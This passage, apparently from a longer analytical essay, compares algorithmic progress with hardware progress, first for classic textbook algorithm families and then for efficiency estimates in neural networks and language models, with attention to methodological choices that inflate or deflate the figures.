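To compare these jumps with hardware, Sherry and Thompson converted the total gain of each family into an average yearly rate:

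```
yearly improvement = (steps of first algorithm ÷ steps of best algorithm)^(1/t) − 1
```

Here *t* is the number of years they averaged over. They ignored years before 1940 because a method known to the ancient Greeks would otherwise have a rate close to zero.

The annual rate of improvement depends on when the count of years ends. Kadane's trillion-fold gain for maximum subarray is about 25,000% a year if the count stops in 1982, but 93% a year if it continues to 2019. Sherry and Thompson probably continued the count, because they describe the families with rates above 1,000% as ones that went from exponential to polynomial algorithms, and maximum subarray never had an exponential one. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026), a later survey from the same MIT group, also counts all the years since the first algorithm.

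Sherry and Thompson measured hardware progress by the average growth in SPECint scores from 1978 to 2017, a 50,000-fold gain, or about 32% a year. Moore's two-year doubling requires 41% a year, so fewer algorithm families would have outpaced transistor counts than outpaced SPECint scores.

The algorithm and hardware figures also cover different periods. Sherry and Thompson found that 34% of the known families improved in the 1970s, more than in later decades, but their hardware series starts only in 1978. For example, the time needed to optimally arrange a binary search tree, which stores items so that a program can look them up quickly, fell from exponential to n log n by 1971. This family counts among the great successes of algorithms, but its growth rate did not improve during the years the hardware figure covers. A comparison over the same years would probably favour hardware more.

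### Half the families stood still

Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The results at three problem sizes were:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family | Doubling time of the median family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
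| 1 million items | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| 1 billion items | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

For the median algorithm family, algorithmic progress overtakes hardware progress only at a problem size of about 1.06 trillion items. Storing that many eight-byte numbers takes more than eight terabytes, so few users have problems this large.

A single step from n² to n log n, spread over 75 years, would give yearly improvement rates of about 6%, 16% and 26%, close to the medians in the table. The median family therefore gained about as much as one such step over most of the history of electronic computing.

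Later writers have quoted different shares from the same table. MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, a copy of the university's press release, gives 43% for "large computing problems" and leaves out the 18% and 30%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives 30–43% for problems of a million items, although 43% is the share for a billion items. The error may come from Sherry and Thompson's introduction, which uses the same range for "moderate-sized problems". *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) understates the share, reporting that only 14% of algorithms improved faster than Moore's law. That is the share that improved by more than 1,000% a year, far faster than hardware.

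### Starting from brute force

The first algorithm in a family is often impractical for large problems. An example is matrix chain multiplication, the task of finding the order of multiplying a series of matrices (tables of numbers) that requires the fewest multiplications of individual numbers. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) illustrates the task with three matrices, *A*, *B* and *C*, of sizes 6×5, 5×8 and 8×4. Multiplying *A* by *B* first takes 432 multiplications, while multiplying *B* by *C* first takes 280.

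Brute force checks every order in which a chain of matrices can be multiplied, and 30 matrices have about a quadrillion orders. In 1973 Sadashiva Godbole published an algorithm that takes about n³ steps for n matrices, and in the early 1980s T. C. Hu and M. T. Shing reduced this to n log n. Sherry and Thompson list this family among those with an exponential gain. But nobody used brute force to order 1,000 matrices, so the recorded speedup didn't save any user that much time.

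If we start with Godbole's algorithm instead, the family improved by 71% a year at a million matrices, still well ahead of hardware. At a thousand matrices, which is probably more realistic, the rate is 28%, slightly below the hardware rate of 32%. Similarly, starting the maximum subarray family from Grenander's second algorithm instead of his first lowers its rate at a thousand items from 39% to 18%.

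Brute-force starting points therefore inflate the share of families that improved faster than hardware, especially for small problems. At a thousand items, that share is 18%, and about 14 of the 18 percentage points come from families that began with an exponential algorithm. If all of these families fell behind hardware when measured from a practical algorithm, the share would drop to about 4%. Some would probably still improve faster than hardware, so the corrected share should lie between 4% and 18%.

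There are two reasons not to dismiss the exponential gains altogether. A polynomial algorithm lets people solve problems they could not have attempted before, which is valuable even if it saves no one any time. Also, when the first published algorithm for a problem is already good, the formula shows no improvement, even though the algorithm is much faster than brute force.

### Constants and unused algorithms

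An algorithm with a better growth rate can still be slower in practice if each step involves much more work. Comparing n² with n log n assumes that the dropped constants are about the same size. If newer algorithms usually have larger constants, the survey overstates progress.

Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting steps in the published descriptions. Only 11% of the papers gave such counts, so they usually had to reconstruct them. Counting sort, for example, goes through its data in four loops of about n steps each, so its count is 4n, although its complexity is O(n). They obtained counts for both the first and the last algorithm in 65% of the families, and the gains were nearly identical with and without constants. In families that went from exponential to polynomial complexity, the constants fell by 28% on average.

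The main exception is fast matrix multiplication. The ordinary method takes about N³ steps to multiply two N×N matrices. In 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method that takes about N²·³⁷⁶, which would mean about 74 times fewer steps for N = 1,000. Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of this method or its successors, because their constant factors are enormous. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the only exact algorithm that beats n³ for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network relies on fast matrix multiplication, so it may not be practical either.

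The check is reassuring for the families it covers, but the other 35% may be worse. Sherry and Thompson acknowledge that complicated algorithms tend to have large constants and are harder to count. Any remaining error therefore probably makes algorithms look better than they are.

Counting steps also ignores the time a processor spends waiting for data. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, estimate that access to main memory has sped up by only about 3% a year since 2000. An algorithm that takes fewer steps but jumps around in memory may therefore save less time than its step count suggests.

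### What the worst case leaves out

Sherry and Thompson used worst-case complexity because it requires no assumptions about typical inputs and because researchers report it most often. But users mostly care about ordinary inputs. Quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting methods, usually needs about n log n steps, but its basic version needs about n² on its worst inputs. By the survey's measure, it is therefore no better than the simplest sorting methods.

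Linear programming, one of the 113 families, shows how far theory and practice can diverge. The standard versions of the simplex method take exponential time in the worst case. By that measure, the 43,500-fold speedup on Bixby's planning problem, which came from better versions of the method, would count as no improvement. The major theoretical advance came in 1979, when Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time, but in practice it was much slower than simplex.

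The rules also exclude nearly everything that made MIP solvers faster. Cutting planes, presolving and heuristics save a great deal of computation on many real instances, but none is known to prevent running time from growing exponentially in the worst case. When an algorithm family moves from one exponential algorithm to another, Sherry and Thompson record no effective improvement, because both are too slow to be practical for a thousand items or more.

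Such improvements can be very large at smaller sizes. The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. Checking every order takes about n! steps, while a method from 1962 takes about n² × 2ⁿ. For 20 cities, the 1962 method takes nearly six billion times fewer steps, but the survey counts this gain as zero. The focus on the worst case probably understates the progress that users saw on difficult problems, although it can also count an algorithm few people would choose as progress, as it does for LP.

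### Textbooks as a filter

A sample of problems drawn from textbooks is much broader than one drawn from success stories, but it is still selective. Liu notes that textbook problems are likely to be very well studied. Well-studied problems have had more chances to improve than obscure ones. A problem may also enter textbooks because someone found a clever new algorithm for it. Both effects make progress look faster than it is for computing problems in general.

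Textbooks include other problems because they are basic. Liu's list includes finding duplicate entries and generating all permutations, for which simple methods are already close to the best possible. Such families lower the median. It is hard to say which effect is larger, and no one has drawn a random sample of the problems that computers spend time on.

Every family also counts equally, however often people use it. Creating, inserting into, deleting from and searching a self-balancing tree are four separate families in Liu's list, while linear programming is one. Regrouping the families changed the results little, although it could have changed them a great deal. The earlier draft had 128 families instead of 113, and the shares that beat hardware were 17%, 30% and 45% instead of 18%, 30% and 43%. The median overtook hardware at 1.23 trillion items instead of 1.06 trillion.

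### Why many families stopped improving

Families may stop improving because researchers can't find a better algorithm or because none exists. Liu investigated this by collecting lower bounds, which are proofs that no algorithm can take fewer than a certain number of steps. In sorting, for example, a thousand items can be in 1,000! different orders, and each comparison between two items can rule out at most half of the remaining orders in the worst case. Any method based on comparisons therefore needs at least about 8,530 comparisons, while merge sort needs about 10,000.

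By Liu's count, 64% of the families already have an algorithm with the best possible growth rate, and another 15% are close. This helps explain why the share of families that improved fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s. It also makes past rates of improvement a poor guide to the future, since most families cannot repeat a step like the one from n² to n log n.

The 64% figure is generous because it includes 22 families for which both the best algorithm and the lower bound are exponential. Many of these lower bounds depend on the widely believed but unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP, which implies that a large class of difficult problems has no polynomial algorithms. A faster exponential algorithm would still be useful, too. Li and colleagues put the share of optimal families at only around half.

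### Memory, parallel machines and approximation

The MIT group has since added five families and examined some of what the original survey left out. Rome and colleagues looked at memory use in 118 families and more than 800 algorithms. Nearly 80% of the families had no asymptotic improvement in memory use since their first algorithm. In the rest, improvements outpaced the speed of memory access, but that speed grows only 3% a year, so a tenfold gain over 75 years would be enough to beat it. In 17% of the families, users now have to choose between a faster algorithm and one that needs less memory.

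In *Progress in Parallel Algorithms*, Tontici (2024) found that since the 1980s, parallel algorithms, which divide the work among processors, have brought improvements on more problems than sequential algorithms have. Li and colleagues put the speedups at 10 to 100 times on personal computers and about a million times on supercomputers. Dividing the work does not reduce it, so these gains do not count as algorithmic progress, but they help explain how users benefited from machines with many cores.

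Approximation can reduce the amount of computation but gives a less accurate answer. Li and colleagues collected 332 approximation algorithms with a guaranteed limit on the error and found that they gave significant gains for about a fifth of the 118 problems. At particular problem sizes and error limits, 85–90% of the problems had no noticeable speedup. Excluding approximate methods therefore understates progress greatly for a minority of problems and hardly at all for the rest. The count still omits heuristics without a guarantee, which include many of the methods people use in practice.

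Solving one instance of the travelling salesman problem exactly, with 85,900 stops, took 136 years of processor time, even with methods specially adapted to it. An approximation algorithm can handle up to 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest one. This counts as an enormous speedup only if the user can accept a route that may be longer.

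## Estimates for neural networks

Neural networks give approximate answers, so researchers measure progress by choosing a level of accuracy and tracking how much computation it takes to reach it. By most estimates, that amount has fallen faster than Moore's law alone would predict. But estimates of the yearly reduction range from less than twofold to about 60-fold, partly because they are based on different definitions of algorithmic progress.

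### The same test score with less training

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program feeds examples to the network, compares its output with the correct answer, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For a language model, which learns to predict text, the total is roughly:

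```
operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text
```

Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. If a later model reaches the same test score with a tenth as many operations, training has become ten times as efficient.

Researchers who count operations instead of seconds do not need to find an old machine. However, two networks with the same test score may differ greatly in abilities that the test does not measure, whereas two LP solvers that both find the optimum have done the same job. The count also usually covers only the final training run, omitting failed experiments and the computation needed to use the finished network.

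### Separating hardware from spending

OpenAI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, gives a factor of 8 over six years. The remaining factor of about 37,500 came mostly from developers spending more money and running more processors in parallel.

Total computation reflects this growth in spending, so it is the wrong figure to compare with algorithmic progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimate that algorithms became 25 times as efficient over the same six years. That is about three times the 8-fold improvement in hardware, but far less than the 300,000-fold growth in total computation. Algorithms can therefore outpace Moore's law even when most of the improvement in AI comes from larger training runs.

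Hernandez and Brown used Moore's law as a stand-in for computation per dollar. Actual training costs reflect several kinds of progress. In the DAWNBench competition, for example, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed accuracy fell 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Better algorithms, better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of each chip all contributed.

### Matching a classifier from 2012

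Hernandez and Brown worked out how much training later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. In their test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time.

By 2019, a network called EfficientNet needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet. It used half as many operations for each pass through the photographs and needed 22 times fewer passes. Moore's law gives only an 11-fold gain over the same seven years. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown compared this doubling time with that of the MIP series that doubled in speed every 13 months, and suggested that heavily studied optimisation problems might have an algorithmic Moore's law of their own.

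Hernandez and Brown also found a 61-fold gain in three years for machine translation and an eightfold gain in one year for Go. They acknowledge that everyone already agreed progress in both fields had been large. The Go figure compares two programs from the same company, so it is weak evidence of the pace of a whole field.

The factor of 44 is sensitive to small choices. The last third of AlexNet's training raised its score only from 78.8% to 79.1%. With 78.8% as the target, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls the size of the parameter adjustments, but only for the later networks. This often made those networks look two to four times as efficient. Without this change, the 25-fold gain up to 2018 might have been as low as 6- to 12-fold, close to the hardware factor of 8.

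Other choices reduced the measured improvement. The copy of AlexNet in the test started from better initial parameters than the original, and nobody had tuned the later networks for such a low accuracy target. The comparison also starts in the year when a network first reached that target, so it leaves out the breakthrough that made AlexNet possible. Hernandez and Brown think this omission makes the factor of 44 an underestimate.

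Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the choice of target can change the result even more. An early network can reach an easy target with a little more computation, which makes algorithms seem to matter little, but it might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly everything. The old and new chess programs showed the same pattern. Hernandez and Brown also checked a harder ImageNet target and found a doubling time of 17 months, so their result may depend less on the target than this objection suggests.

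### Threefold a year for language models

For *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted an equation to published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, because retraining hundreds of old models would be expensive. The models had all been tested on Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its "loss" on a test is low when it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually follow.

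The equation starts from a known pattern, called a scaling law:

```
loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β
```

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues represented progress by multiplying *N* and *D* by factors that grow every year. A model from 2023 then behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it does. If the factor for *N* doubles every 24 months and the factor for *D* doubles every 12, for example, the efficiency of computation doubles every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8.

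With the real data, efficiency doubled every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), or grew about 2.7-fold a year. Even at the slow end of that interval, efficiency would have grown 1.8-fold a year, compared with 1.41-fold for Moore's law, with a doubling every two years.

Extended over the whole period from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient. (A gain that large takes about ten years at 8.4 months per doubling, so the calculation seems to count both the first and the last year.) No comparison in the data shows a gain of even 10,000 times, so the figure is a projection, like the 82 years in PCAST's example.

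Over the same period, the computation used for training grew about a million-fold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues therefore attribute 60–95% of the improvement in language models to larger training runs and only 5–40% to algorithms. They still estimate that algorithms improved much faster than Moore's law, which accounts for a factor of only about 23 in the million-fold growth in computation.

The estimate assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time, which is clearly false because some have much better methods than others. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reports Parker Whitfill's criticism that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval for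 the 2024 estimate also widened, to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

### Sixfold a year across 38 tests

Most tests of AI become useless for measuring progress within a few years, because new models get nearly everything right. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. It gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and a model should score 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65.

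They then related capability to the number of training operations:

```
capability = k × ln(operations) + b
```

The number *k* measures how much extra computation helps, and *b* measures the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). To find *k*, Ho and colleagues needed models that differ in size but share the same methods. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta and with four models each:

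| Family used to estimate *k* | *k* | Yearly gain among the most capable models | Yearly gain among the most efficient models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold | 8-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold | 30-fold |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 6-fold | 9-fold |

The main estimate is sixfold, with a range from 1 to 50. A small *k* means extra computation helped little, so better methods must explain more of the improvement. Twelve models therefore largely determine the result for the whole field. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figures but found no good reason to exclude them.

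One of the last two columns follows the most capable models, which often lead because of very large budgets, and the other follows the models that are most efficient per operation. Following the most efficient models raises the estimate by half, much as choosing the best solver for each instance does.

### Catching up with an existing model

The highest recent estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published, like Grace's survey, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher found that the computation needed to match an existing model fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

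Scher used an index that averages ten tests and set thresholds at 5 points, 10 points and so on. For each threshold, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model had. This gave yearly rates for twelve thresholds. Nine are between 2-fold and 26-fold, and the other three are about 70-fold, 210-fold and 30,000-fold.

Different averages of these twelve rates support very different headlines:

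| Way of averaging | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| Median | 16-fold |
| Geometric mean | about 30-fold |
| Geometric mean with Scher's weights | 57-fold |
| Ordinary mean | about 2,500-fold |

The weights are subjective, as Scher's full post makes clear. The highest thresholds, which only a few models had reached, have a weight of zero. The 45-point threshold, which produced the rate of 30,000, has a substantial weight, and excluding it lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold. Its yearly rate is also extrapolated from less than seven months of data. Extrapolating from such short periods can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the computation. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

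Choosing record-holders also makes the method vulnerable to errors, because a model is likely to set a false record if its computation is underestimated. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year until he corrected such errors. Estimates can also be too high if they start with an unnecessarily large model, which exaggerates later reductions in computation, just as starting with brute force does for textbook algorithms. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to pass each of the four lowest thresholds, although weaker models that used less computation had probably passed some of them earlier.

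The index probably also favours recent models, because it includes tasks that developers in 2023 were not trying to solve. In the discussion below the post, a critic added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests, and that some test questions may have leaked into their training data. The critic still agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate for catching up. Although the two disagreed about the method, their forecasts for the following year were fairly close, with Scher expecting a 20-fold gain and the critic about 13-fold.

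### Learning from other models' outputs

Matching a capability is easier than reaching it first, partly because later developers can learn from the leader. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much computation to train. Scher's method would count this as a 33-fold gain, but there is no saving if we include the computation used to train BERT, which brings the total to 103% of BERT's.

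Both ways of counting are reasonable. A company that can already use the large model needs only the 3%. But distillation does not show that anyone could have first reached the same capability with so little computation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, while Scher included them because future developers will also be able to learn from existing models. Neither rule is easy to apply, because developers often don't disclose whether they used distillation.

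Newer models can also shift computation from training to use. Scher checked his estimate with two models from the Qwen series. The newer one, released seven and a half months later, performed better and used about a tenth as much computation in training. But it was a reasoning model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, so it cost more to run than the older model despite being smaller. Measures of training efficiency don't include this added running cost.

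Other estimates measure the cost of using models. *Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that the price of a given level of performance fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about threefold a year to algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this figure with Epoch AI's estimate for training and a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The agreement among the three may be a coincidence rather than evidence of a single rate, because the price estimate concerns the use of models and the Epoch AI estimate concerns their training.

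### Gains that grow with scale

In his review for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He finds this figure hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model would be nearly a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not look different enough to account for that.

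To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed one improvement at a time from a small language model and measured how much more training it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the training needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, the tested changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an older design, although multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7. Published estimates for three innovations they did not test bring the total to about 76, far below 22,000.

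The switch from LSTMs to transformers explains much of the gap. Many language models before 2017 were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what came before. Transformers, which replaced them, can look directly at any earlier token. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at several sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one, which takes more computation. They extrapolated that the advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of training runs in 2017.

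The same thing happens in sorting, where merge sort gains more over a simple method as the list grows. Here is an example with invented numbers. Two designs perform equally well with one unit of computation. Each tenfold increase in computation then reduces the old design's error by 20% and the new design's by 25%:

| Computation used by the old design | Computation the new design needs for the same error | Gain |
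|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none |
| 1,000 | 210 | 5-fold |
| 1 million | 45,000 | 22-fold |
| 1 billion | 9.6 million | 100-fold |

Nobody invents anything between the first row and the last, but if developers move down one row every few years, a researcher who measures the gain at each period's scale will record steady algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured trend arose this way, from larger budgets rather than a stream of new ideas.

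Gundlach and colleagues identified a second gain that depends on scale. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to use extra computation mostly for larger models. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. This correction matters more in larger runs, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain at 3.7-fold for 2023. They assume that developers had followed the earlier advice, which is uncertain for many models. To the extent that developers had, part of the measured progress came from correcting a recent mistake.

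For a training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, typical of notable models in 2023, the factors multiply as follows:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 |
| All other innovations included | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

In large training runs, algorithmic gains averaged 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. In a small run of 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. Algorithms may therefore have outpaced hardware in large runs but not in small ones.

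As in the SAT experiment, the credit algorithms get depends on the order of the changes. The new methods give a gain of about 20-fold if they come before the large budgets and about 3,360-fold if they come after.

The choice of starting model can determine whether there is any progress at all. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that use mixture of experts, a later refinement. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary transformers, a growth rate of zero. In their paper on *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that a single efficiency factor hides any dependence on scale.

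The figure of 3,360 is much less certain than the small-scale measurements. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusions require extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. In his review, he quotes a total of more than 20,000 at 10²³ operations, apparently from an earlier version of the paper, which shows how much the result can change. Gundlach and colleagues also found little research on how best to scale up LSTMs. LSTMs might scale better if they were tuned as much as transformers have been, which would shrink the gap.

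### Better algorithms or better data

Developers have also improved the text they train their models on. The threefold rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* includes gains both from better text and from learning more from the same text, because the paper's equation cannot separate the two. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that better data contributed most of the gain, although he sees signs that new designs and training methods have recently begun to matter more.

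Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained models with the different combinations and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10¹⁹ operations, the gains from 2019 to 2025 were:

| What changed | Total gain | Gain per year |
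|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only | 3.7-fold | 1.24-fold |
| Training text only | 12-fold | 1.51-fold |
| Both | about 15-fold | 1.57-fold |
| Transistor count, if it doubled every two years | 8-fold | 1.41-fold |

In this experiment, whether algorithms outpaced Moore's law depends on whether better data counts as algorithmic progress. There is a good case for counting much of it, because the newest collection owes its quality largely to programs that filter web pages, for instance by predicting which ones will improve a model. Such a program reduces the computation needed to reach a given score, as other algorithmic improvements do. Text written by paid experts is harder to classify, because it adds information that the developer did not have before.

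The choice of tests also affects the result. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than models trained on the older collection it was supposed to improve on. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so much of the material in the Pile may not have helped. The ranking might well be different on a test of programming.

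Patel and Han expect the balance between data and model recipes to change in larger models. Careful filtering helps small models a great deal because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large models can absorb more text of uneven quality. Some improvements to model recipes help large models more, since their main purpose is to keep very large training runs stable. The threefold advantage of data over model recipes may therefore be smaller at the scale of the leading companies, where nobody has published a comparable experiment.
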